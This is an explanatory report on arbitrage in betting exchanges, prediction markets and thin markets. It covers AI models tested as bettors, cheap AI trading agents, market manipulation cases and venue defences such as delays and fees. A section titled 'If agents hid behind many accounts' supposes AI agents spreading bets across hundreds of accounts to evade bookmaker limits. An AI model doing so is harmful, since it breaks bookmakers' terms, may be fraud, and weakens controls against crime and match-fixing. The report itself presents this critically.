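A betting exchange matches customers who back an outcome with customers who bet against it, and charges a commission. Prediction markets work similarly. Neither loses money when a customer wins, so they usually have no reason to turn winners away. A consultant told the Massachusetts regulator that the best solution to limits was to admit exchanges, prediction markets and bookmakers that welcome skilled bettors (Dorson, 2025, *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited*).

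These venues have grown quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that during the 2026 football World Cup, Kalshi's app had more daily users than DraftKings or FanDuel, the two largest American betting apps. Armani (2026), in *Prediction markets are the real winners of the World Cup*, put trading on the tournament at Kalshi and Polymarket at 19 billion dollars, more than customers staked with all legal American sportsbooks. That figure is notional volume, which usually counts a contract at its one-dollar payout even if the buyer paid ten cents, so the comparison makes prediction markets look larger relative to sportsbooks than they are.

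An arbitrageur can also place one side of a trade with a bookmaker and the other on a prediction market. Decimal odds of 2.10 are equivalent to a contract price of about 47.6 cents (1/2.10). If the opposite contract costs 49 cents, the pair costs 96.6 cents and pays a dollar. Only the bookmaker account is then at risk of being limited, though a limit there can still end the trade.

On prediction markets, winners face fast competitors. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* examined 75 million order-book snapshots from 173 games between 4 February and 4 March 2026 and found seven usable price gaps within single basketball markets. With at most $100 in each trade, these would have earned $210 in total, mostly from one game. The researchers checked each market only every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds, so they would have missed many shorter gaps.

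They also searched for gaps between two linked contracts on the same game. One pays if team A wins, and the other pays if team B wins or loses by one point. Together they always pay at least $1, but the pair cost less than that in 290 usable cases. All but 11 of these occurred during play, mostly in the last minutes. The median gap during play lasted 16 seconds, and the median gain across all 290 cases was 1.01%. In 77% of cases, the offers ran out before a trader could spend $100, after about 15 contracts on average.

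Trading on all of these gaps would have earned $559.59 over the month, or just under two dollars per gap. The calculation assumes no trading fees, and a fee of half a cent per contract would cancel the median gain. Both contracts would have paid if team A had won by exactly one point, but that did not happen in any of the games with a gap.

### AI models as sports bettors

Several tests in 2026 had AI models bet on football. They mostly measured forecasting, which an arbitrageur doesn't need.

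In *KellyBench*, Grady and colleagues had five models bet simulated money on the 2023–24 Premier League season, one matchday at a time. Each model started with the equivalent of £100,000 and played the season five times. The models received past results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds, and could write their own forecasting programs. They had to place at least one bet every matchday, but it could be as small as a penny.

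All five models lost money on average. GPT-5.4 lost 7.9% of its starting balance, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 11.2%, and the other three lost between 52% and 90%. Only 3 of the 25 runs ended in profit, and 6 lost everything. The models lost mainly because their probabilities were less accurate than the odds, but they also made more basic mistakes. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct formula for sizing its bets, failed to run it, and accidentally staked 98% of its remaining balance on one match.

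The formula, called the Kelly criterion, shows why forecasting errors are so costly to an ordinary bettor. It gives the share of the balance to stake as

(r × p − (1 − p)) / r

where *p* is the chance of winning and *r* is the profit per dollar staked. At odds of 2.10, *r* is 1.10. If the chance of winning is 50%, the formula recommends staking 4.5% of the balance. If it is 45%, the result is negative and the best choice is not to bet. A bettor who is wrong by five percentage points therefore turns a good bet into a bad one. A sure bet has no such problem, because its stakes depend only on the odds.

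In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) let four models bet up to a virtual $100 on each of the tournament's 104 matches. The models made their forecasts about a day before kick-off and could search the web.

| Bettor | Bets | Total staked | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $1,519 | −18.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $8,660 | +3.7% |
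| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $1,471 | +8.0% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | $6,305 | +10.3% |
| $100 on the favourite every time | 104 | $10,400 | +10.0% |

Three of the four models made money, but favourites won more often in this tournament than their odds implied. None of the models' forecasts were more accurate than the odds, and all four models picked the same outcome in 92% of matches. Most of the difference in returns came from how much they staked and how often they bet against the favourite. Claude bet against the favourite 58% of the time and lost 24% on those bets. In *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a separate test on the same tournament, six models picked the right result 63.9% of the time, about as often as the bookmaker's favourite won.

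Neither betting test gave the models a chance at arbitrage. The odds carried a margin of about 5%, so covering every outcome of a match would normally have lost money. An agent that reads the rules would still be useful, as it is on prediction markets. Standard football bets settle on the score after 90 minutes, so someone who backs Germany to win with a bookmaker and buys a contract against Germany reaching the next round could lose both bets if Germany wins on penalties.

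### If agents hid behind many accounts

An arbitrageur whose account has been limited can open more accounts or use friends' accounts. An agent could make this much easier at scale by spreading bets over hundreds of accounts and varying their amounts and timing. Opening accounts in other people's names breaks bookmakers' terms and may be fraud. Rhodes warns that limits may push customers to use illegal bookmakers and multiple accounts, which undermines controls against crime and match-fixing.

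Bookmakers and regulators already look for bets placed by someone other than the account holder. In September, *FanDuel Voided Bill Simmons's Bets After He Admitted Proxy Betting* (Tupikova, 2026) reported that the podcaster had given his login to his daughter's boyfriend. By November, the Massachusetts regulator had sent FanDuel to a formal hearing over the bets, according to *Massachusetts Sends FanDuel to Hearing Over Simmons Proxy Bets* (Tupikova, 2026). Massachusetts requires bookmakers to log customers' internet addresses, so an agent that logs in from a data centre on a customer's behalf could leave a trail similar to a human proxy's, even if the customer had told it what to do.

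Bookmakers can offer casual customers reasonable odds partly because they can limit bets from customers who cost them money. Suppose a bookmaker earns $5 on every $100 that ordinary customers stake and loses $4 on every $100 that arbitrageurs stake. If arbitrageurs supply 2% of the money, the bookmaker earns $4.82 per $100. If arbitrageurs use hidden accounts to raise their share to 20%, it earns $3.20. To get back to $4.82, it would have to take another $1.62 per $100 from everyone, which would lower the odds on an even match from 1.90 to about 1.87. The necessary increase might be smaller, because worse odds leave fewer sure bets and some arbitrageurs would give up.

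Bookmakers might also lower the maximum stake on every new account, or stop offering the generous odds that create sure bets. Removing those odds would bring bookmakers' prices closer together, but casual bettors who shop around would lose some of the best offers. Yang describes a 1992 model by Shin in which bookmakers protect themselves by offering worse odds, especially on outsiders, because some customers they can't identify have inside information.

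Tighter checks would affect many people who aren't arbitrageurs. In Britain, bookmakers already restrict hundreds of thousands of losing accounts, and better-hidden arbitrageurs would probably make them suspicious of more losing customers. AI may also help bookmakers decide which accounts to restrict. The Massachusetts regulator asked bookmakers in 2025 whether they use AI to set customers' limits, and in September 2026 it ordered a survey of how every licensed bookmaker in the state uses AI (Tupikova, 2026, *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report*).

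## What happens in very small markets?

Professional traders mostly left very small markets alone because watching them cost more than their price gaps were worth. An AI agent can watch one for a few dollars a month. Its profit may not last, because it takes only a few agents to trade away the gap in a thin market. Prices in thin markets are also cheap to manipulate.

### Two hundred dollars a month

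Suppose the same item trades on two small venues, and 20 times a month a price gap opens that yields 2 cents on each of 500 units. Each gap is worth $10, so all 20 are worth $200 a month. Someone who checks both venues for ten minutes, six times a day, spends 30 hours a month on it and would earn less than $7 an hour even if they caught every gap.

An agent that checks prices every five minutes makes 8,640 checks in a 30-day month. If each check uses 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, then at the prices in Anthropic's *Pricing*, the agent costs about $6.50 a month with Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's cheapest model, and $518 with Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest generally available one. The stronger model would lose money here, even though it costs 20% less than the previous version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The owner could also have the cheaper model compare prices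 and call the stronger one only when a gap appears, with each hundred calls to the stronger model costing about $6.

The $200 is a best case. If each gap lasts only one minute, an agent that checks every five minutes catches about one in five, worth $40. A fee of half a cent per unit on each venue would halve that. Capital matters less than in large markets, because at 50 cents a unit the agent needs only $250 on one venue and 500 units on the other. Watching another market costs $6.50 more, so a gap worth $20 a month can be profitable.

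### Where automation has already arrived

Software already trades in several kinds of small market, but most of it follows fixed rules.

| Market | Software | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Newly issued tokens | Probably fixed rules | Real trades |
| Event tickets | Fixed rules | Enforcement cases |
| Online marketplace listings | Fixed rules | Real listings |
| Used goods | AI agents | Real deals among colleagues |
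| Counter-Strike items | Fixed rules | Real trades |
| Counter-Strike items | AI agents | Test on past prices |
| RuneScape items | Advice tools, one of which its maker describes as AI | Players place the trades |

Anyone can issue a token within seconds on pump.fun, a site on the Solana blockchain that sets each token's price by a formula. *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (Gafarov, 2026) covers 200,443 launches over 88 hours in late September 2026. More than half of those with complete records never attracted more than one SOL, Solana's own coin, which was worth about $72 in mid-November.

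Gafarov identified groups of wallets that repeatedly acted together, for example by buying the same tokens or sharing a source of funds. When at least two known members bought a token early, the members together took out an average of 0.21 SOL more than they put in, compared with 0.04 SOL for other early buyers with similar timing and spending. People who bought after the first minute collectively put in 2.34 SOL more than they took out, although many still held tokens. The records don't show what software anyone used, but wallets that regularly buy within five seconds of a launch probably follow fixed rules.

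Copying these groups doesn't work. Gafarov simulated a trader who buys as soon as public records reveal a group, and the trader lost between 4% and 11% per trade in all 32 set-ups, about as much as someone buying at random. In a separate test, a simple rule that bought fast-rising tokens earned 5.4% per trade before costs, 3.7% after fees, and 0.6% after allowing for worse prices than those quoted. A one-second delay turned that into a loss of 9.9%.

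*Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) reports that "sniper" bots, which buy at launch, are widespread but barely affect how a token performs. They mainly shift profits from slower retail traders to early buyers. Tokens with bots that post comments performed better, so an agent that reads comments to judge public interest could be reading other bots' output.

**Tickets.** Organisers often sell tickets below what fans would pay, which leaves a profit for resellers, and limit how many each customer can buy. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, fined three companies a total of $3.7 million for using bots to buy more than 150,000 tickets (Robertson, *FTC fines three ticket scalping companies for illegally using bots*).

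The FTC later sued another reseller, Key Investment Group. In announcing the lawsuit, the FTC said the company had used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets for one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six per customer (Claims Journal, 2025). That is an average of fewer than six per account. The company denies using bots. In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the case, rejecting the argument that resellers with thousands of accounts are immune if they don't use bots (Koenig, 2026, *FTC's BOTS Suit Survives Because Law Not Just About Bots*).

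**Marketplace listings.** Many sellers on sites such as Amazon use repricing software, which changes their prices when rivals change theirs. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers' programs reacting to each other. One set its price for an out-of-print textbook at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost more than $23 million. Eisen suspected that the more expensive seller didn't own the book and planned to buy it from the other if anyone ordered it, which would have been an attempt at arbitrage.

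Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long marketplace in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees without asking them to approve each deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, the company gave some people a weaker model. The same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did. On average, the stronger model got $2.68 more when selling an item and paid $2.45 less when buying one, in a market where the median price was $12.

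People with the weaker agent rated their deals as fair as everyone else did, so they would have had little reason to switch agents. A reseller could buy from weak agents and sell through a strong one, but a profit of a few dollars per item would barely cover the cost of moving the goods.

**Online games.** Players of Counter-Strike 2 trade decorative weapon "skins", some worth thousands of dollars. In 2018 its maker, Valve, began locking each item for seven days after a trade. Dot Esports reported that Valve said outside services were using automated accounts to mimic players, and that some of these services had become a channel for fraud. Valve later disabled 2,800 bots holding items worth about $2 million, according to Mein-MMO. The lock still applies, so an arbitrageur bears a week of price risk on every item.

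*CSTrader* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on past prices from this market. Each of seven models started with a simulated $10,000 and traded from 25 September to 15 November, while an index of skin prices fell 15.62%. Returns ranged from −6.48% to +7.58%. Four models made money, and the other three would have done better holding cash.

The test also assumed a 2% fee, close to what outside sites charge, although its prices came from Valve's official market, which charges sellers about 15%. At 15%, a skin bought for $100 has to sell for about $118 to break even. Money from sales on the official market can't leave Valve's platform, much as capital controls keep the proceeds of bitcoin sales inside some countries. The agents were also betting on price changes rather than trading on price gaps between markets, and the test assumed that their orders didn't move the price.

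In the game Old School RuneScape, most of the tools advise players instead of trading for them. GE Tracker's *OSRS Flipping Features* advertises price alerts and more than 675,000 users. Cillian's *Flipping Copilot* describes an "AI-powered" assistant that suggests what to buy, at what price, and when to cancel an offer. The assistant has 9,510 installs.

### Why copies remove the profit

In a thin market, an arbitrageur's own orders move the price. Each purchase uses up the cheapest offers on one venue, and each sale uses up the best bids on the other. Suppose the gap in the first example starts at 4 cents and shrinks by one cent for every 250 units traded. An agent that trades 250 units earns 3 cents on each, or $7.50. Trading 500 units earns 2 cents on each, or $10, and trading 750 earns 1 cent on each, or $7.50. The agent therefore earns the most by trading 500 units, which leaves half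 the gap open.

Other agents that find the same gap will trade some of what is left. If *n* agents each trade the most profitable amount given what the others trade, the gap shrinks to 4/(n + 1) cents and each agent earns 800/(n + 1)² dollars a month.

| Agents | Gap left | Monthly profit each, before running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 cents | $200.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 cents | $88.89 |
| 5 | 0.67 cents | $22.22 |
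| 10 | 0.36 cents | $6.61 |
| 11 | 0.33 cents | $5.56 |

If each agent costs $6.50 a month to run, the tenth roughly breaks even and the eleventh loses money. With ten agents, the market would have nearly consistent prices and almost no profit for anyone.

Agents that don't account for one another do worse. If two copies of the same agent each assume they are alone, they trade 1,000 units between them, close the price gap completely and earn nothing. With three copies, the price on the more expensive venue ends up 2 cents below the price on the other, and each copy loses about $10 if all trade at the final prices. In practice, the fastest copy would probably still profit and the slowest would lose more.

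A popular alert tool can have much the same effect when it sends thousands of players to the same item. Profits per conversion on Polymarket fell similarly, though that market is far larger than any of these.

### Moving a thin price

A price set in a thin market can matter a lot if a larger contract depends on it. Suppose a pool holds 10,000 tokens and $10,000, so the price is $1, and a futures contract on another venue settles at the pool's price. Buying 1,229 tokens for $1,402 pushes the price to $1.30. If the price then falls back to $1, the manipulator loses $172 on the tokens, ignoring fees. But a manipulator who already holds futures on 100,000 tokens gains $30,000 if the contract settles at $1.30.

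Arbitrage agents can make this manipulation more expensive by selling tokens into the pool whenever its price is too high. If the contract used the average price over an hour and agents corrected the pool every minute, the manipulator would have to push the price up 60 times, at a cost of about $10,300. The manipulation would still be profitable with futures on 100,000 tokens, but not with futures on 30,000. However, the agents would need tokens to sell, and few people keep a stock of an obscure token in case someone manipulates it.

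Something similar happened in October 2022 at Mango Markets, a crypto platform that ran on code and let customers borrow against the value of their positions. Avraham Eisenberg held a large futures position tied to MNGO, Mango's own token, and drove up the token's price by buying it on other exchanges. This inflated the value of his position enough for him to withdraw about $110 million of other customers' assets as loans. Prosecutors told the jury that "the more he pumped, the more he could steal", while his lawyers called it a successful and legal trading strategy, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*.

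The jury convicted him in 2024, but the judge overturned all three convictions in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). One reason was that the case had too little connection to New York, where prosecutors brought it. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that, to show a connection, prosecutors relied partly on a vendor whose Manhattan staff had helped identify the manipulation.

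On the wire fraud charge, the judge also found that Eisenberg had made no false statement. Mango Markets had no terms of service and no requirement that borrowers repay, and its own software calculated the value of the collateral, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Prosecutors appealed, arguing that the judge had ignored critical evidence and read the law too narrowly.

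The ruling doesn't mean that traders are free to move prices in thin markets. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge assessed the trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, not by what Mango's code allowed.

Trading bots can also be exploited. Toon (2026) reports in *Code is Law* that in November 2026 a judge acquitted two brothers of wire fraud and money laundering after they had taken $25 million from trading bots on Ethereum in 2023. An agent that reacts predictably to prices in a thinly traded market is an easy target, and its owner may not get the money back.

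### Better prices or fewer traders

Agents could make small markets better for casual users. In the example with ten agents, the price gap between venues falls from 4 cents to 0.36 cents. If both prices move equally, someone selling on the cheaper venue gets about 1.8 cents more per unit, and someone buying on the more expensive one pays about 1.8 cents less. Agents that work overnight would also give sellers a buyer when nobody else is trading.

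The losers are people who leave offers open without watching them. Suppose a hobbyist offers 100 units at 50 cents each when they are worth 48, and once a month news raises the value to 60. If someone takes the offer before the hobbyist changes it, the hobbyist loses $10. Without agents, the hobbyist might update the offer in time half the time, so the average loss is $5 a month. A 2-cent margin on 250 ordinary sales would cover that. If agents always get there first, the average loss doubles and the hobbyist needs a 4-cent margin. Casual buyers then pay 2 cents more, which roughly cancels what they gained from the smaller gap. If they buy less as a result, the hobbyist may give up, much as depositors can leave a pool that loses too much to arbitrage.

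The better outcome seems more likely for things that already have a price somewhere else, such as game items that trade on several sites, because the agents' trades narrow the gap between those prices. New tokens usually have no outside price to correct, and evidence from pump.fun suggests that fast buyers there mostly take money from slow ones. Ticket resale is similar, since fans pay more and the organiser gets nothing extra.

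Market operators' rules can also change the outcome for everyone. Valve's seven-day lock slows trading bots, but it applies equally to a player who wants to swap one skin for another.

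## Who gains when gaps close faster?

Customers gain when arbitrage keeps prices in line, but some of the arbitrageurs' profit comes from the traders who post prices for others. Those traders recover the loss by quoting customers worse prices. Research on shares and currencies puts the cost at a small fraction of a percent per trade, which may add up to billions of dollars a year. The programs in that research competed mainly on speed, whereas AI agents compete more on how much they can read and how many markets they can watch.

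### Two reasons for a gap

In the sixty-cent example, a coin costs $100.00 on exchange A and $100.60 on exchange B. Suppose arbitrage brings both prices to about $100.30. Buyers on B then pay 30 cents less and sellers on A receive 30 cents more, without opening a second account or comparing prices. Buyers on A and sellers on B lose 30 cents each, so part of the effect is a transfer between customers. The rest is a net gain, because coins go from people who would sell for $100.00 to people who would pay $100.60.

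Gaps like this often open because many customers on one exchange want to buy at once and use up the cheapest offers. An arbitrageur who sells to them supplies coins when that exchange is short of them. *Toxic Arbitrage* (Foucault, Kozhan and Tham, 2017) describes such trades as good for both sides.

Other gaps open because news has changed one price but not yet the other. The arbitrageur then profits at the expense of whoever has been slow to update a quote. Foucault and colleagues call these gaps toxic, and economists call the loss adverse selection. Latency arbitrage is the practice of trading against an outdated quote before its owner corrects it.

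### What a stale quote costs customers

Suppose a dealer thinks a share is worth 100 and offers to buy at 99.95 and sell at 100.05. The dealer earns 0.05 on each ordinary trade. Then news raises the share's value to 101, and an arbitrageur buys at 100.05 before the dealer can change the price. The dealer loses 0.95, which takes 19 ordinary trades to earn back.

If arbitrageurs make 5 of every 100 trades in this way, the dealer breaks even by earning 0.05 per ordinary trade. If they get faster and make 10 of every 100, the dealer has to earn 0.10, so ordinary customers pay twice as much to trade even though none of them has dealt with an arbitrageur. In general, the dealer's break-even margin equals the share of trades that hit a stale quote multiplied by the size of the price jump.

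Depositors in a crypto pool bear the same kind of loss, called loss versus rebalancing, and they can't correct the quote because a formula sets it.

### The race to be first

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the arms race on the design of exchanges. Exchanges process messages one at a time, so one firm comes first even when all firms see the news at the same instant and have the same equipment. If ten equally fast firms race over a stale quote, the firm that posted it cancels in time in only one race out of ten, on average.

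Firms therefore spend money to be slightly faster. Aldridge describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms share $10 million a year of these profits, and a faster connection costs $4 million. If neither buys it, each earns $5 million. If only one buys it, that firm takes all the profits and keeps $6 million. If both buy it, they split the profits again and keep $1 million each. Each firm earns more by buying the connection, whether or not the other does, so together they spend $8 million and customers' prices are no better.

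Ordinary market data can't show these races because they leave out the losers. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest British shares over nine weeks in autumn 2015, including failed attempts to buy or cancel.

The typical share in the top 100 had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about £2, and a fifth of races lost money when valued one second later. But races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares.

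Six firms won 82% of the races. They made about 80% of the trades that hit quotes in races, but had posted only 42% of those quotes. On balance, they took money from everyone else who posted prices.

The researchers estimate that the races cost other trading about 0.53 basis points, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Traders paid a spread of just over 3 basis points, so ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper if dealers passed on the whole saving. The researchers estimate the cost across share markets worldwide at about $5 billion a year. They extrapolated that figure from large British shares in 2015, so it is only rough. It is also a poor guide to thin markets, where a stale quote can be wrong by much more.

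### When arbitrage became easier to automate

Foucault and colleagues studied a change much like the arrival of cheap AI agents. Until July 2003, traders on the currency platform Reuters D-3000 had to enter orders by hand. That month, the platform began letting them connect programs that could read its prices and place orders. Arbitrageurs were among the first to do so.

The researchers had every order and trade in three currency pairs from January 2003 to December 2004. They found 172,044 cases where a trader could profit by turning dollars into euros, euros into pounds and pounds back into dollars. The profit was typically $6 or $7 on every $100,000.

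The study separated harmful gaps from harmless ones by looking at what prices did next. If the price that had opened the gap soon moved back, a burst of buying or selling had probably caused the gap. If the other prices moved to match it, news had probably arrived and some quotes were out of date. By this test, 48% of the gaps were harmful, or "toxic", and in about two-thirds of those, arbitrageurs reached the stale quote before its owner did.

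After the new connection launched, gaps closed 6.7% faster, or about 0.1 seconds sooner. Spreads widened as arbitrageurs got to the gaps first more often. A 1% increase in their chance of being first raised the quoted spread by 2.3% to 5%, depending on the currency pair, which cost traders about $131,000 a day. The launch helps to show that faster arbitrage caused the wider spreads, but anything else that changed in currency markets that summer could have affected the result.

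Automation doesn't always widen spreads. In the same year, the New York Stock Exchange automated the publication of its best quotes. According to Aldridge, a well-known study used that change to measure the effect of algorithmic trading and found that spreads narrowed. One plausible reason for the difference is that the New York system kept quotes up to date, while the Reuters connection mainly helped people who traded against existing quotes.

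### Can arbitrage make everyone together worse off?

A race that only moves money from dealers to arbitrageurs does not change the total gains from trading, apart from the cost of the equipment. Wah, Barr and colleagues (2013) argued in a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, that latency arbitrage also reduces those gains.

Their simulation had one stock trading on two exchanges. The 250 traders arrived 13 or 14 milliseconds apart on average, each to buy or sell one share. They saw the best price across both exchanges only after a delay, so one trader might offer a share at 105 on the first exchange while another, who had not yet seen the offer, bid 109 on the second. An infinitely fast arbitrageur bought from the first trader, sold to the second, and kept the difference.

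Across 200 runs at each length of delay, the traders and the arbitrageur together gained less than the traders did without the arbitrageur. With the arbitrageur, spreads were wider, but prices tracked the share's underlying value better. Orders went through at most 30 milliseconds faster.

The loss comes from matching traders too soon. Suppose a buyer values a share at 104 and the only seller present values it at 103. If they trade immediately, the pair gains 1. If the buyer waits and meets a seller who values the share at 97, the pair gains 7. The arbitrageur connects the first pair before the better match arrives. *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets*, a follow-up in which traders could choose their strategies, again found lower total gains.

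Duffin and Cartlidge (2019), in *Agent-Based Model Exploration of Latency Arbitrage in Fragmented Financial Markets*, reproduced the original result in their own copy of the simulation, where total gains with long delays were about 7% lower when the arbitrageur was present. But the traders set their prices at random and never asked for more than a small profit, so they often accepted poor matches. When Duffin and Cartlidge replaced them with traders who adjusted their prices to what others were offering, the arbitrageur raised total gains instead.

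The adaptive traders are probably a better model of markets with AI agents, since even a simple agent can detect that it is selling too cheaply. However, neither simulation included professional dealers who widen their spreads after losses, and those wider spreads are the main cost that Foucault and colleagues measured.

### What changes when agents can read

An advantage of microseconds matters less in small markets. When orders in Duffin and Cartlidge's simulation arrived at regular intervals, the arbitrageur earned nothing once those intervals were longer than the delay in the public price. A very fast bot would gain little from its speed in a market with one order a minute, where price gaps last mostly because nobody is looking for them.

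Agents that do look can make posting prices riskier. The hobbyist in the previous section would lose $10 a month if agents always reached a stale offer first. Running an equally fast agent might not be worth it for the hobbyist, because it would win about half the races and save $5 a month but cost $6.50 to run. A professional who quotes in thousands of markets can read each news story once and use it in all of them, so quoting may become more concentrated in large firms.

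Whether agents widen spreads overall depends on which gaps they close and who reaches those gaps first. An agent that sells when a burst of buyers has pushed up one venue's price gives those buyers a better deal. An agent that trades on a court ruling before the quoter has read it profits at the quoter's expense. Trades on Polymarket are public, so researchers could sort them by whether prices later moved back, as Foucault and colleagues did with currencies.

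Cheap entry should spread the profits more thinly. Agents would keep entering until their combined costs used up the available profit, as happens with the bots that probe rollups for arbitrage. The quoter would lose the same amount however many agents entered, but most of that money would go to companies that sell AI models, much as the speed race sends money to companies that build fast connections.

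Better models could also concentrate profits. In Anthropic's marketplace experiment, people represented by the stronger model got better prices. But traders can usually rent the same models, so a firm gets a lasting advantage only if it has a model or data that others can't buy. Agents that use the same model finish reading at about the same time, so the first to send an order again wins.

Fast bots already dominate the shortest contracts. Dune, a blockchain data company, classified the traders who accept offers on Polymarket and found that bots had a larger share in markets that settle sooner. Chepkova notes that longer contracts, such as those on elections, still leave more room for human judgement, so an agent that can read has the most to add there.

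Agents could also discourage people from looking for new information. The model in *High‐Frequency Trading and Market Performance* predicts that faster trading narrows spreads but reduces research, because traders who learn something new have less time to act on it before others react. A person who spends a week investigating an obscure event might buy only a few contracts before agents watching that market notice and buy the rest.

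### Auctions, delays and fees

Venues have several ways to protect the people who post prices, but most were designed for bots that react in milliseconds and work less well against an agent that takes ten seconds to read a document.

| Remedy | Effect on a millisecond bot | Effect on an agent that takes ten seconds | Cost to ordinary customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction every tenth of a second | Removes most of its advantage | Very little | No trades between auctions |
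| Delay of 20 to 250 milliseconds | Gives quoting software time to cancel | Very little | Offers may disappear before an order goes through |
| Delay of several seconds | Gives quoting software ample time to cancel | Helps quoters who react within the delay | A noticeable wait |
| Fee for accepting an offer | Removes small gaps | Removes small gaps | They pay the fee too |

**Auctions.** Budish, Cramton and Shim propose replacing continuous trading with an auction about every tenth of a second. All trades in an auction happen at the same price. In the earlier example, the dealer with the stale offer at 100.05 would usually have time to withdraw it. If the dealer were too slow, arbitrageurs would bid against each other, which would push the price close to 101 and leave the dealer with most of the money.

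The drawback of auctions is that no one can trade between them. Aldridge reviews evidence from Taiwan's stock exchange, which had shortened its auction interval from 25 to 5 seconds by 2014 and switched to continuous trading in 2020. After the switch, prices became more accurate and trading became easier in small and medium-sized shares, while prices in large shares improved only slightly. But faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller shares lost more. The proposed auctions would run every tenth of a second, 50 times as often as Taiwan's, so the drawback might be much smaller.

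Existing European auctions also depend on other markets for their prices. The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's market regulator, found that 99.9% of orders in them followed a price set elsewhere. Not everyone could trade this way, because some orders have to set the price.

The American stock exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 millionths of a second. Other venues delay only orders that accept an existing offer, so that quoters can cancel first. In the model in *High‐Frequency Trading and Market Performance*, delaying everything except cancellations removes the waste caused by fast trading as well as frequent auctions do.

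Kraken's *Maker Protection* added a 20-millisecond delay of this kind to 59 of the exchange's derivatives markets in September 2026 and to 112 more in October. Kraken exempts its ten most heavily traded perpetual futures markets to avoid slowing active traders there.

The delay can give a bot an unfair advantage if the bot is allowed to cancel its order during the wait. It can send a buy order, watch prices elsewhere, and cancel if the price falls or let the trade go through if it rises. Polymarket closed this loophole on 5 June 2026 by making orders on its short-term crypto and finance contracts irrevocable during their 250-millisecond delay, according to *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026). On Kraken, cancelling a waiting order only stops the unfilled part from staying on the order book afterwards. Kraken also prevents traders from blocking their own waiting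 orders with another of their own offers.

Choosing the length of the delay seems to be difficult. Polymarket cut its delay on crypto markets from 250 to 50 milliseconds on 17 August, then raised it to 150 milliseconds on 4 September. It had introduced a separate 20-millisecond delay for its perpetual futures in June, according to its changelog for that product (Polymarket, 2026).

Delays this short protect quoters who use software, but a person can't cancel an offer in 150 milliseconds. Betfair, the British betting exchange, holds bets for several seconds during matches, which gives people a chance to react when someone in the stadium sees a goal before it appears on television. A prediction market on an election months away could probably use a longer delay without bothering most customers, to give people more time to respond to agents that read the news.

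In January 2026, Polymarket introduced a fee for accepting offers on its 15-minute crypto contracts, which had been free to trade. According to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets*, the fee was aimed at bots that, like one of the leaderboard wallets, bought when the odds lagged behind exchange prices. The fee on 100 contracts at 50 cents was about $1.56, and it fell as the odds moved further from even, according to the news site of the crypto exchange MEXC. Polymarket paid the money to the traders who posted offers.

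A bot that buys 100 contracts at 50 cents when they are worth 53 now makes $1.44 instead of $3.00, because it pays a $1.56 fee. If they are worth 51, it loses 56 cents, so it should leave the offer alone. The fee therefore protects quoters from small pricing errors but lets small gaps stay open. An ordinary customer who buys at the right price pays the same fee.

Polymarket later also changed how it settles its short crypto contracts. Since August, it has used an average price instead of the price at a single moment. For the five-minute contracts, the average now covers 60 seconds, so a jump in the final second moves the settlement price by only about a sixtieth as much.

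Fees don't necessarily go to the people they are meant to protect. When Polymarket raised its sports fee rate from 0.03 to 0.05 earlier in 2026, it cut the share it paid to quoters from 25% to 15%, so quoters received the same amount per trade as before (0.03 × 25% = 0.05 × 15%). Under rules that took effect on 20 November, quoters receive between 0% and 15% of the fees their offers generate, depending on how much they trade. The top tier of traders who accept offers gets 60% of its fees back, so a busy bot can pay much less in fees than a casual customer.

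## Does arbitrage stop or spread a crash?

Arbitrage usually makes a crash on one venue shallower by bringing in buyers from other venues, but it also spreads part of the fall to those venues. In two of the best-documented flash crashes, in American shares in May 2010 and in crypto in October 2025, arbitrage between venues weakened just when sellers needed it most. Programs with fixed rules amplified both crashes. There is no public evidence that AI agents have caused a flash crash.

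### How selling moves between venues

Suppose a coin trades at $100 on four venues, and the price on each falls by $1 for every 1,000 coins sold there. Someone sells 4,000 coins on venue A. Without arbitrage, the price on A falls to $96 and the other three prices don't change. With arbitrage, traders buy on A and sell on the other three until each venue has absorbed 1,000 coins and the price is $99 everywhere.

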